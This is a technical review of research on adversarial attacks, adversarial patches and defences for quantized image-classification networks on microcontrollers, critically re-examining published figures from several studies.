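The Boundary attack made much larger changes to the inputs of the quantized networks. The average length of these changes rose from 0.19 on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network to 1.38 on the 8-bit one, and from 7.15 to 25.56 on the coffee plant data. Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision increases the average distance to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. A geometric model by Gorsline, Smith and Merkel predicts the same for coarser weights.

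The transfer results rule out an increase of that size. Images that AutoAttack changed by an average length of 0.17 to fool the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Most images therefore lie within about 0.2 of an 8-bit decision boundary, and the Boundary attack's changes were roughly eight times longer than necessary on CIFAR-10 and about nine times longer on coffee plants. The boundary may have moved a little, but most of the measured distance is probably due to the attack performing poorly under rounding.

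Costa and Pinto's other evidence comes from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the 32-bit network. On the resulting images, accuracy was 6.6% at 32 bits, 46.1% at 16 bits and 78.4% at 8 bits. But DeepFool stops just past the 32-bit network's decision boundary. If quantization shifts that boundary slightly, in no particular direction, about half the images will end up back on the correct side. This would roughly match the 16-bit result, even if the boundary were no further from the original images.

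### Changes smaller than one brightness level

A simpler explanation at 8 bits is that CIFAR-10 images have 256 brightness levels per colour, so an 8-bit input removes any change of less than half a level. The table compares accuracy with the average size of each change (the total change divided by the number of altered values) for five transferred attacks. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack appears in two versions.

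| Attack | Average change, in levels | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.16 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| CW, overall length | 0.25 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| CW, largest change | 1.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The 8-bit network resisted the three attacks that changed the input by about a quarter of an 8-bit level or less, which rounding mostly erases, but not the two that changed it by about one level. An ordinary 8-bit camera would also erase such small changes before the image reached a 32-bit network, so much of this apparent robustness comes from the image format rather than the quantized network.

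Rounding is only part of the explanation. GeoDA's changes averaged almost four levels, yet both quantized networks kept 66% accuracy on its transferred images. Like DeepFool, GeoDA stops close to the decision boundary, so small disturbances can undo its attacks.

Costa and Pinto infer from PGD attacks of increasing size that quantization shift can also enlarge bigger perturbations. On CIFAR-10 and the coffee plant dataset, accuracy fell smoothly at 32 and 16 bits but in sudden steps at 8 bits. However, no transferred attack did more damage at 8 bits than at 32, apart from the small difference in clean accuracy.

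They attribute some of the poor transfer to gradient misalignment. On CIFAR-10 and person detection, the gradients of the quantized networks were at right angles to those of the 32-bit network (a cosine similarity of 0.00). This is hard to believe at 16 bits, because rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network, and the AutoAttack images, which were made mostly by following the 32-bit network's gradient, worked almost equally well on the 16-bit and 32-bit networks. Bernhard and colleagues also found gradients at right angles, but they had trained their networks separately, whereas the quantized networks here are rounded copies of the 32-bit one. On coffee plants the similarity was 0.99, so the two zeros may be measurement errors.

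An attacker who has the 32-bit network needs to change each value by only about one level. With that limit, AutoAttack reduced the 8-bit person detector's accuracy from 91.0% to 2.2%. On coffee plants, a limit of about two levels reduced accuracy to 9.5%.

### Six defences before and after quantization

Four of the six defences change the training. Costa and Pinto applied each one at 32 bits and then quantized the network.

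- Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network instead of on plain labels.
- PGD adversarial training uses images attacked with PGD, here with a limit of about two brightness levels.
- Ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial images from other networks, here made with PGD and FGSM.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training also penalises the distance between the network's representations of clean and attacked images.

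The other two defences clean the image before the network classifies it. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colours and smooths the image. PixelDefend uses a second, generative network to rebuild the image so that it looks more like the training data.

Each attack column gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 32 bits and then at 8 bits. "CW" is the version that limits the largest change, and "Square" is the version that limits how much each value can change.

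| Defence | No attack, 8-bit | DeepFool | CW | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 6.6 / 78.4 | 0.0 / 5.6 | 7.1 / 9.8 | 6.1 / 82.3 |
| Distillation | 82.6 | 8.6 / 75.8 | 0.0 / 5.0 | 65.1 / 65.7 | 71.0 / 85.5 |
| PGD training | 81.8 | 11.0 / 43.4 | 2.0 / 18.0 | 69.3 / 73.2 | 66.0 / 79.0 |
| Ensemble training | 85.6 | 9.5 / 77.4 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 5.3 / 8.2 | 6.5 / 66.0 |
| Sinkhorn training | 81.3 | 10.9 / 45.8 | 3.5 / 19.0 | 67.1 / 72.3 | 63.4 / 73.6 |
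| Feature Squeezing | 83.0 | 81.4 / 81.1 | 70.5 / 71.4 | 70.1 / 70.6 | 76.3 / 80.4 |
| Pixel Defend | 84.9 | 77.2 / 83.2 | 53.9 / 58.6 | 39.4 / 55.2 | 75.8 / 81.2 |

Costa and Pinto count a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stays within 20 percentage points of the undefended network's clean accuracy, which means at least 67.5% for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. PGD and Sinkhorn training pass this test under AutoAttack, and quantization does not reduce their robustness. Li and colleagues also found that 8-bit rounding preserves the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

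AutoAttack could change each value by only one level, while the usual limit is eight. The CW attack made changes of up to about five levels, well beyond the changes used in training, and accuracy at 8 bits fell to 18% with PGD training. These networks would probably do badly against attacks at the usual limit.

Under DeepFool attack, the 8-bit network's accuracy was 78.4% without PGD training and 43.4% with it. Costa and Pinto convincingly attribute the drop to the size of the attack's changes to the input. PGD training moved the 32-bit network's decision boundary further away, so DeepFool had to make changes about five times as large, which were big enough not to be lost in rounding. The undefended network scored higher only because the changes used against it were so small.

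Distillation raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7% to 65%, but CW still reduced the 32-bit network's accuracy to zero, and the average length of DeepFool's changes grew only from 0.08 to 0.09. This looks like gradient masking again. Ensemble training was designed to stop transferred attacks, but it did not help against AutoAttack. Costa and Pinto believe it would have done better with stronger attacks during training.

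Costa and Pinto state that a defence that works at 32 bits always works after quantization, but their figures include an exception. Under GeoDA, Sinkhorn training on coffee plants kept 93.6% accuracy at 32 bits, 6.4% at 16 bits and 86.8% at 8 bits. That pattern looks more like an error than a real effect.

Other figures are doubtful too. Three of the training defences left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with about 80% accuracy under the Boundary attack, even though this attack keeps only images that the network misclassifies. The 8-bit person detector with PGD training was more accurate under the Square Attack (88.0%) than without an attack (78.5%). Many of the results are multiples of half a percent, which would fit samples of 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

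### Why cleaning the image fails against larger changes

Feature Squeezing has the best results in the table, but the comparison is unfair because Costa and Pinto attacked the retrained networks afresh and tested the two cleaning defences only on images made before the defence was in place. They argue that such defences cause gradient masking, which would make new attacks misleading. However, gradient masking is a reason to use a stronger attack rather than omit new attacks. Athalye and colleagues had already used the straight-through estimator (STE) to break a defence that reduced the bit depth of images.

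Feature Squeezing failed to protect the 8-bit network from AutoAttack and CW on coffee plants, even against these old images. Accuracy was 14.4% under AutoAttack and 15.2% under CW, compared with 75.5% under the Boundary attack.

The defence's two steps, smoothing and colour reduction, work only on small or isolated changes. Smoothing replaces a pixel with a value typical of its neighbours, which removes a single odd pixel but not a change that the neighbours share. Colour reduction is another rounding step. With 4 bits per colour, neighbouring values are 17 brightness levels apart. A change of one level disappears in about 16 cases out of 17 and otherwise grows to 17 levels, while a change of 17 levels always survives.

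Costa and Pinto attribute the failure to the larger coffee images, in which the attacks alter more pixels, but the attacks altered nearly every value in the CIFAR-10 images too. The settings seem at least as important. AutoAttack's limit was more than twice as large on coffee plants, and the smoothing window was only two pixels wide on images with almost 50 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. For the 32-bit network, Costa and Pinto also set the colour depth to 8 bits, which leaves an ordinary image unchanged.

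### What fits on the chip

The microcontrollers covered here have a single core and at most a few megabytes of memory, and they cannot run Linux. Defences that change only the training suit them best, because they don't make the finished network larger or slower.

Feature Squeezing adds work for every image. The chip can reduce the colour depth with a simple bit shift, but smoothing takes more arithmetic. Costa and Pinto recommend the defence only for microcontrollers with a floating-point unit or a digital signal processor (DSP), which speeds up such arithmetic. The original method can also detect attacks by comparing the network's outputs for the squeezed and unsqueezed images, which requires running the network twice.

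Pixel Defend is too large for an STM32F4 microcontroller. Its generative network has more than 2 million parameters, which even at 8 bits would fill the chip's 2 megabytes of flash and leave no room for the classifier. Costa and Pinto tested it only on CIFAR-10, because it grows with image size and their own hardware could not handle the other two datasets.

They suggest combining PGD or Sinkhorn training with Feature Squeezing on chips that have a DSP, and expect the overhead to be "probably insignificant". They did not test the combination or measure its speed.

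### Attacking through a copy

Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit models are generally more robust than 16-bit and 32-bit ones. Huckelberry and colleagues object that the attacks used to reach this conclusion were unsuited to quantized networks. They used the same two MLPerf Tiny tasks and the attack described earlier, in which the attacker sees only the labels the device outputs, trains a full-precision copy on them and computes adversarial images on the copy.

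They tested this on 1,000 images per task at the usual limit of 8/255:

| Task and target | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection, 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit version by 47.3 points and that of the 32-bit version by 44.6 points. With 1,000 images, this 2.7-point gap could easily be chance. On person detection, FGSM did slightly more damage at 8 bits and PGD slightly more at 32 bits. Huckelberry and colleagues write that the CIFAR-10 attacks transfer equally well to both versions, and they attribute the small differences on person detection to randomness in the attack.

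Yet they also call the attack's effectiveness "hardware-specific" and say that it exploits weaknesses unique to quantized networks. They base this on how the attack ranks against others. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, it did far better than the attacks that use probabilities, the best of which lowered accuracy by 19.7 points in Costa and Pinto's tests. On the 32-bit network, the Square Attack lowered accuracy by 82.2 points, far more than theirs did. But the ranking changed because the Square Attack performed differently on the two networks. Their own attack did about the same damage to both, and nothing in it depends on rounding. That similarity is the more useful finding, because it means that 8-bit precision gave no protection against this attacker.

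The ranking also mixes attacks of different sizes. Huckelberry and colleagues allowed changes of eight brightness levels, while the Square Attack with a per-value limit allowed about four. Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack images did more damage to the 8-bit network with changes of a single level, because they were generated from the 32-bit network it was made from. An attacker who can only buy the device may have to work from an imperfect copy of the network, which is a much weaker starting point.

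Accuracy on person detection fell by at most 12.7 points, probably because the attacks relied on poor copies of the device's model. The copies classified only 70% to 72% of images correctly, against 85.6% for the original. They agreed with the device on about 80% of images, but with two classes, guessing would already give about 50%. Huckelberry and colleagues consider this explanation, but also suggest that a task with only two classes has a simpler boundary, so an attack has to change images more to cross it. Costa and Pinto's results make that unlikely, since a change of one brightness level was enough to reduce the 8-bit person detector's accuracy to 2.2%.

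Huckelberry and colleagues did not test any defended networks. It is still unknown how much adversarial training would help an 8-bit network against an attack that uses a copy of the network.

### Making a network harder to copy

Another option is to interfere with the copying. Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, added this goal to quantization-aware training (QAT). Their loss is

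$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \alpha\, D_{KL}(f_Q \,\|\, f_L)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which keeps the quantized network $f_Q$ accurate. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the output probabilities of $f_Q$ differ from those of the original 32-bit network $f_L$. Because of the minus sign, training increases this difference, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. For a picture of a truck, the original might give "truck" 90% and the quantized network 60%, with the rest spread over unrelated classes. The label is still correct, but an attacker who uses these probabilities to train a copy is training it on misleading data.

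Khaled and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 networks. The table gives error rates for the defended network and for a copy trained on its answers to 50,000 images. The researchers made the copy with the strongest of their three copying attacks.

| Dataset | Network, ordinary QAT | Network, DivQAT | Copy, ordinary QAT | Copy, DivQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
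| CIFAR-100 | 36.3% | 42.4% | 58.5% | 65.3% |
| Traffic signs | 7.2% | 6.9% | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| House numbers | 5.8% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 21.0% |

The gain is modest, and the defender can lose more accuracy than the copy does. On CIFAR-10, the defender loses 4.5 points and the copy loses 3.1. Khaled and colleagues say that the method doesn't compromise accuracy, but they compare it with the 32-bit network, which was less accurate than the one with ordinary QAT. The defence worked much better against two attacks that generate their own query images. With one of them, the copy's error on house numbers rose from 6.6% to 84.1%. However, those attacks used 20 million queries, which would take almost eight days at 30 frames a second, the rate of the camera that Huckelberry and colleagues used.

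The bigger problem is that the defence acts on probabilities. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work if the attacker sees only labels, which is the access Huckelberry and colleagues assume. Khaled and colleagues also measured only how well an attacker can copy the network, not whether adversarial images made on the copy still fool the original. The copy doesn't have to be very good for those images to work. On CIFAR-10, a copy that agreed with the original on about 83% of images was enough.

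### Large changes to a few pixels

None of these experiments used patches. Huckelberry and colleagues warn about stickers and printed clothing, but in their tests they made small changes to the whole image.

The attack closest to a patch is JSMA, which Costa and Pinto ran on the undefended networks. It makes large changes to the colour values that matter most to the 32-bit network. On coffee plants, it altered an average of 88 values out of about 150,000, some by most of the brightness range. This reduced accuracy to zero at 32 bits and from 97.0% to 28.4% at 8 bits. On person detection, altering 46 values reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Rounding the image cannot erase changes this large. But JSMA chooses its values separately for each image, and they may not be adjacent, so an attacker could not simply print them on a sticker.

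## How adversarial patches act on quantized networks

Most of the evidence on how adversarial patches affect quantized neural networks comes from the 2024 study by Guesmi and colleagues. They found that patches made on a 32-bit network still work on its quantized versions, and concluded that quantization alone is not a defence. The conclusion holds, but quantization protected the network much more in some of their tests than in others.

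### From 32 bits to 2

In these transfer attacks, Guesmi and colleagues optimised each patch on a 32-bit classifier and then applied it to 8-, 5-, 4- and 2-bit versions of that classifier, most of them made with quantization-aware training (QAT). The CIFAR-10 patches measured 6 by 6 pixels. For ImageNet, their 2025 paper describes a subset of 1,000 images, so chance alone can shift a result by about 3 percentage points.

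The table shows some of the attack success rates (ASR). The GAP row comes from *TriQDef*, the 2026 paper by the same group.

| Attack | Dataset | Network | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 87.22% | 83.73% | 77.30% | 74.18% |
| LAVAN | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 88.95% | 85.56% | 79.81% | 77.19% |
| LAVAN | ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 98.08% | – | 59.97% | 52.25% |
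| LAVAN | ImageNet | Inception v3 | 89.10% | 60.12% | 55.32% | 50.66% |
| DPR | ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 83.46% | 59.32% | 55.82% | 49.87% |
| GAP | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 95.79% | 59.65% | 48.70% | 40.69% |

On CIFAR-10, LAVAN's ASR was 9 to 13 points lower at 2 bits than at 32 across five networks. Guesmi and colleagues reasonably call this reduction modest. But they also say that quantization fails to disrupt patches efficiently on ImageNet, where LAVAN's ASR on ResNet-34 fell by 46 points. GAP's ASR fell by 55 points on CIFAR-10. A patch that fools a 2-bit network on half of all images is still a serious threat, but quantization removed a large part of the patch's effect in the last two cases.

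### Errors that need no patch

Guesmi and colleagues don't say whether their ASR counts every wrong answer or only images that the network classified correctly without the patch. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi and colleagues give clean accuracies for two of the networks. If the ASR counts every error, the share of correct answers that the patch turned into wrong ones is lower than the ASR:

| Network | Bits | Errors without a patch | ASR | Correct answers lost to the patch |
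|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10.6% | 86.43% | 85% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 21.8% | 73.08% | 66% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 32 | 14.8% | 98.08% | 98% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 2 | 26.1% | 52.25% | 35% |

On this reading, 2-bit precision cuts the patch's effect on ResNet-34 by almost two-thirds. The estimate is rough because the networks in the two papers may have been trained differently.

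One result in the 2024 study suggests otherwise. Guesmi and colleagues report that an unnamed, undefended network had 25.73% accuracy on patched images at 32 bits and 25.72% at 2 bits. Its accuracy on clean images was 74.45% at both precisions. Networks at such different precisions are unlikely to agree this closely, so the 2-bit figures may belong to the 32-bit network.

### Why do patches lose so much at 8 bits?

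Rounding is a poor explanation for the ImageNet results. Of the 38 points Inception v3 loses, 29 come between 32 and 8 bits, although 8-bit rounding hardly changes a network's predictions and leaves a patch's colours intact. Quantization-aware training (QAT) could be responsible, because retraining changes the weights, so the patch is then applied to a somewhat different network.

But vision transformers show the same fall, and Guesmi and colleagues quantized those after training. On Swin-S, LAVAN's ASR dropped from 91.80% to 62.11% at 8 bits with min-max calibration, and from 93.10% to 63.72% with percentile calibration, which clips the most extreme activations. In their 2025 paper, Guesmi and colleagues add DeiT-B, another transformer, which lost 29 points with either rule. (The 32-bit figures for DeiT-B are 93.63% and 90.12%, depending on the rule. A 32-bit network has no ranges to calibrate,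 so differences of 3 or 4 points probably mean nothing.)

Guesmi and colleagues give no stopping rule, so the attack may have stopped as soon as it fooled the 32-bit network. If it did, the patched images would lie just past the decision boundary, like the images that DeepFool makes, and a small disturbance could undo the attack. In that case, an attacker could recover much of the patch's lost effectiveness by optimising it for longer.

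It is also unclear which kind of quantization produced the ResNet results on ImageNet. The 2024 study labels the LAVAN figures for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 as QAT. An appendix to *TriQDef* reports the same 24 figures, to the second decimal, as results for post-training quantization (PTQ). QAT is more likely to be the correct label, because PTQ rarely produces a usable network at 2 bits. Either way, the figures come from a single experiment, which can't show that patches survive both methods.

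A patch made on a 4-bit network can also fool networks at higher precision. *TriQDef* (Guesmi et al., 2025) reports that an 8 by 8 pixel LAVAN patch made at 4 bits had an attack success rate of 89.92% on undefended 32-bit networks. On undefended 8-bit networks, the rate was 83.40% after quantization-aware training and 86.78% after post-training quantization. Each rate was less than 2 percentage points higher than that of a patch made at 32 bits.

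*Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that other attacks, mostly noise, worked better when made on an 8-bit transformer and used on the full-precision original than when made on the original and used on the 8-bit version. This would suit an attacker who owns the edge device and wants to attack a full-precision version on a server.

None of these experiments tested a 2-bit network against a patch made at 2 bits. An attacker who has the device would use such a patch, so the 2-bit figures above are probably too low for that case.

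### Targeted patches

The GAP patches had a harder task than the LAVAN patches because they had to make the network classify every image as a truck, whereas the LAVAN patches apparently only had to cause an error. One in ten CIFAR-10 images already shows a truck, so a GAP patch with no effect would have an attack success rate of about 10%. Guesmi and colleagues placed each patch at random ten times and averaged the results.

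The figures changed between the 2024 study and *TriQDef*:

| Network | Paper | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Both | 84.40% | 56.69% | 54.22% | 47.91% |
| ResNet-20 | 2024 | 84.71% | 49.61% | 50.45% | 58.31% |
| ResNet-20 | 2026 | 84.71% | 59.61% | 58.45% | 50.31% |
| VGG-16 | 2024 | 95.79% | 39.65% | 48.70% | 40.69% |
| VGG-19 | 2026 | 95.79% | 59.65% | 48.70% | 40.69% |
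| VGG-19 | 2024 | 95.71% | 52.04% | 48.90% | 64.24% |
| VGG-16 | 2026 | 95.71% | 64.24% | 52.04% | 48.90% |

The two VGG networks have swapped names. Another table in *TriQDef* still lists 95.79% for VGG-16, so the fall from 95.79% to 40.69% is probably for VGG-16, not VGG-19. The other changes all turn an irregular pattern into a steady decline. For the network that starts at 95.71%, the later paper reports the same three quantized results but in descending order. For the network that starts at 95.79%, the 8-bit figure is exactly 20 points higher in the later paper.

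Guesmi and colleagues don't explain the changes, which may be corrections. In both versions, GAP's ASR is between 39% and 65% on the quantized networks in the table and between 84% and 96% at 32 bits, so quantization clearly weakens this attack. But the figures are too unreliable to show whether 2-bit quantization protects better than 8-bit.

Results for dynamic quantization vary even more. At 8 bits, GAP succeeded on 82.40% of images with ResNet-56 but on 41.78% with VGG-16. LAVAN's success rate stayed between 71.58% and 84.03% on the four networks tested. The two attacks had different goals, so the difference in their results doesn't show that LAVAN's design remains more effective under quantization.

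### Tests of what makes a patch survive

Guesmi and colleagues argue that a patch creates strong local features, which quantization can't suppress, and that its gradients stay aligned across precisions. They ran several experiments to support this, but some show only correlation.

Guesmi and colleagues compared the feature maps of the first three convolutional layers for clean and patched images. At every precision from 32 bits down to 2, a region of high activation appeared where the patch was. But early convolutional layers process only a few neighbouring pixels at a time, so any high-contrast square would probably produce such a region, even if it didn't change the network's prediction. A square of random colours would have been a useful control, and would also have shown how many errors come from covering part of the object.

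Shifting and rotating the patch isolates the effect of placement, because nothing else changes. Moving a patch by 18 pixels in both directions lowered the ASR on ResNet-56 from 86.43% to 82.47% at 32 bits, and from 73.08% to 70.10% at 2 bits. Rotating it by 30 degrees had almost the same effect. The patch therefore works without exact placement, but this has little to do with quantization, since the shift lowered the ASR about as much at 32 bits as at 2. The patches probably tolerate these changes because Guesmi and colleagues optimised them over random positions.

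Patch size also affects the ASR directly. On ResNet-56, enlarging the patch from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 pixels raised the ASR from 86.43% to 95.56% at 32 bits and from 73.08% to 84.89% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues conclude that visibility helps a patch stay effective after quantization. However, a larger patch also hides more of the object and gives the attacker more pixels to work with, so testing visibility would require patches of the same size with different contrast. The drop in ASR from 32 to 2 bits was also similar for most sizes, at 13, 15, 13 and 11 percentage points from the smallest patch to the largest.

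The size results for other networks are inconsistent:

- For VGG-19, the 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 patches have identical figures at all five precisions, probably through a copying error. They include an ASR of 90.95% at 2 bits, against 77.19% for the 6 by 6 patch in the main results.
- For the 8-bit ResNet-20, the ASR is 83.73% with a 6 by 6 patch but 57.51% with a 10 by 10 patch, in the baseline for the group's own defence, QADT.
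- The ImageNet tests give size as a "noise percentage", presumably the share of the image that the patch covers. *TriQDef* describes the patches for the 0.08 results as 50 by 50 pixels, which is less than 3% of a 299 by 299 image.

### Transfer between architectures

A patch also works on networks with a different architecture from the one it was made on. LAVAN patches made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 had an ASR of 84.17% on a 32-bit ResNet-56 and 75.21% on a 2-bit one, slightly higher than the 73.08% for patches made on ResNet-56 itself. Two networks trained separately on the same images seem to share whatever these patches exploit, so the similarity between a network and its own quantized copy can't fully explain why the patches transfer.

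Targeted patches transfer much less well. When Guesmi and colleagues moved GAP patches between architectures, the ASR at 2 bits was between 20% and 44%. In three of the eight pairings, the patch succeeded about twice as often on the 8-bit network as on the 32-bit one. A patch made on VGG-16, for example, succeeded on 20.21% of images with a 32-bit ResNet-20 and 44.85% with an 8-bit one. Rounding would not be expected to help a patch this much, and Guesmi and colleagues do not explain it.

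### Gradient similarity

The last experiment compared the input gradients of the 32-bit networks with those of the quantized networks. For patches, the cosine similarity was 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 5 bits, and the 2025 paper also reports 0.10 at 2 bits. For PGD, it was 0.08 at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues see this as one reason patches transfer better than pixel-level attacks.

This is only a correlation, and not a strong one. A similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and at 2 bits the patch and PGD gradients are almost equally misaligned. Between 8 and 2 bits, the similarity for patches fell by nearly two-thirds, but LAVAN's ASR on the CIFAR-10 networks fell by only 6 to 10 points. If alignment caused the transfer, ASR should have tracked similarity more closely.

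Guesmi and colleagues also report that the squared difference between gradients was far smaller for patches (0.0041 at 8 bits, against 0.1807 for PGD). But this measure depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, so short gradients always give a small difference, even if they point in opposite directions.

By 2026 the group had largely given up this explanation. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.06 between the 32-bit gradients and those at 5, 4 and 2 bits. They now attribute the transfer to similar edges and textures in the features and gradient maps. To show that a similarity of any kind causes the transfer, an experiment has to vary the similarity and measure the change in ASR.

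### Large changes without a patch

A simpler explanation is the size of the change. In the 2024 study's PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the quantized networks were more accurate than the 32-bit ones when changes were limited to 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a limit of 0.04, or about ten brightness levels, accuracy was close to zero at every precision. Low precision therefore failed against larger changes even when they were spread over the whole image.

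An independent study, *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (Matachana, Co and colleagues, 2020), also found that attacks transfer to quantized networks. It tested universal perturbations, which add the same faint pattern to every image, and limited the change to each pixel value to ten levels. On CIFAR-10, patterns made using a 32-bit ResNet-18 caused errors on at least 67% of images when applied to its 4-, 3- and 2-bit counterparts. A pattern can therefore transfer to a 2-bit network without being conspicuous or confined to one part of the image.

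Matachana and colleagues also made patterns directly on the quantized networks, but these were less effective, with error rates of 54% to 63%. They attribute this to gradient masking, which could also weaken a direct patch attack on a QNN. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, quantization made little difference to robustness.

### Patches against a nano-drone

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) compared patches made on full-precision and quantized versions of PULP-Frontnet, a network that lets a palm-sized drone follow a person. The network estimates the person's position from a greyscale camera image of 160 by 96 pixels. The attacker shows the drone a patch that makes the network report a position the attacker has chosen, and the drone flies accordingly.

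The researchers loaded the quantized network's integer weights into a floating-point program to compute gradients. The test therefore covers rounded weights but apparently not rounded activations. The table gives the average distance between the attacker's target position and the position the quantized network predicted, so lower values mean a more successful attack.

| What the attacker optimised | Patch from full-precision network | Patch from quantized network |
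|---|---|---|
| Patch only, at fixed random positions | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Patch and position together | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Patch and position in turn | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Together, then position alone | 0.053 | 0.051 |

Hanfeld and colleagues found that patches made on the quantized weights did better than patches made on the full-precision weights with every method. For the best method, which optimises patch and position together, the advantage was 12%, less than the variation they report. When they optimised patch and position in turn, the full-precision patch did four times worse than the quantized one, with large variation. An attacker who has only the full-precision network may therefore get a patch that works almost as well, but can't count on it. With the quantized weights, three of the four methods gave nearly the same result.

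Hanfeld and colleagues also printed patches and mounted them on a second drone to try to lead the first along a set path. This seems to be the only published test of a printed patch on a quantized network, assuming the first drone ran the quantized version, as they say it is meant to.

The victim's average distance from the path was 0.57 metres with only a person to follow, 0.47 metres with only the attacking drone present, and 0.34 metres with both. The standard deviations were 0.22 to 0.25 metres. Hanfeld and colleagues say that the person's own route partly explains the 0.34-metre average, and that drag from the paper kept the attacker slow. The victim did follow the patch, but the attacker controlled the victim poorly. The researchers report no flight with a blank sheet, which would have shown how much the printed pattern mattered.

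### Object detectors and printed patches

Everything above concerns classifiers and one position estimator, but many cameras run object detectors, which find and label each object in a scene. No one appears to have published a test of an adversarial patch on a detector known to be quantized.

The closest studies each cover only part of the problem. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) covers 8-bit versions of the YOLO12 detector, but with degraded images instead of patches. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) covers 280 patches and 28 detectors, and finds that patches made on larger models transfer better than those made on smaller ones. This would help an attacker who has a large detector and wants to fool a small one on a camera, but the study compares models, not bit-widths.

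In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) used two Nvidia Jetson Orin edge boards to test a defence against GAP, LAVAN and a patch that attacks the YOLOv4 detector. But the boards' graphics processors can also run floating-point networks, so a test on them isn't necessarily a test of quantization.

Results for printed patches on detectors conflict, even when quantization is not involved. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a pattern on transparent paper over the camera lens made YOLOv5 miss 42.27% of stop signs, compared with 42.47% in the digital version. However, the camera was filming a computer screen, so the lighting hardly changed, and the patch stayed fixed to the lens.

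*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a harder test, in which printed patches in a desert were "entirely ineffective" against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) also warns that gains in digital tests can collapse in physical settings. However, it lists an earlier patch, 40 by 40 centimetres and worn on the torso, that cut the YOLOv2 detector's average precision (a measure of detection quality) for people from 100% to 25.5%.

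Printing and lighting usually reduce a patch's contrast, so low precision might remove more of its effect than in the digital tests. Nobody seems to have measured contrast loss and low precision together.

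## Existing patch defences after quantization

Quantization weakens adversarial patches but rarely stops them, so quantized networks still need a separate defence. Many patch defences exist for 32-bit networks. Some train the network on patched images, some remove the patch before classification, and some prove that no patch of a given size can change the classification. Very few tests cover quantized networks, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

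### Training on patches

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, introduced the method that Guesmi and colleagues call patch-based adversarial training (PBAT). It minimises the loss on patched and clean images together:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{M,P} L\big(f(x(1-M)+P\cdot M;\,w),\,y\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),\,y)\big]$$

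As before, $M$ marks the patch's position and $P$ is its contents. Half of the images in each batch carry patches. For each one, the training program starts with a random patch and improves its colours over 25 gradient steps. After each step, it also tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The patch must stay out of the central 10 by 10 pixels, where it would hide the object.

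Rao and colleagues tested 8 by 8 patches on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20. The strongest attack, which also optimised the patch's position and restarted from 33 different points, fooled an ordinary network on every image. PBAT reduced the error to 63.3% with random positions and 45.1% with optimised positions. Training on patches of random colours left the error at 99.9%, so the network has to train on patches that fool it. PBAT did not reduce accuracy on clean images, unlike adversarial training on small perturbations.

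These results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Under an attack with 50 steps and three restarts, the same PBAT network's error was only 24.4%.

PBAT adds nothing to the finished network, but with 25 steps on half the images, each training update takes about 13 times as much computation as an ordinary one, before counting the trial moves. Optimising the patch's position may not be the best use of that computation. When Rao and colleagues allowed 50 forward passes per attack, random positions gave 35.7% error and optimised positions gave 56.5%, because the trial moves left fewer passes for improving the colours.

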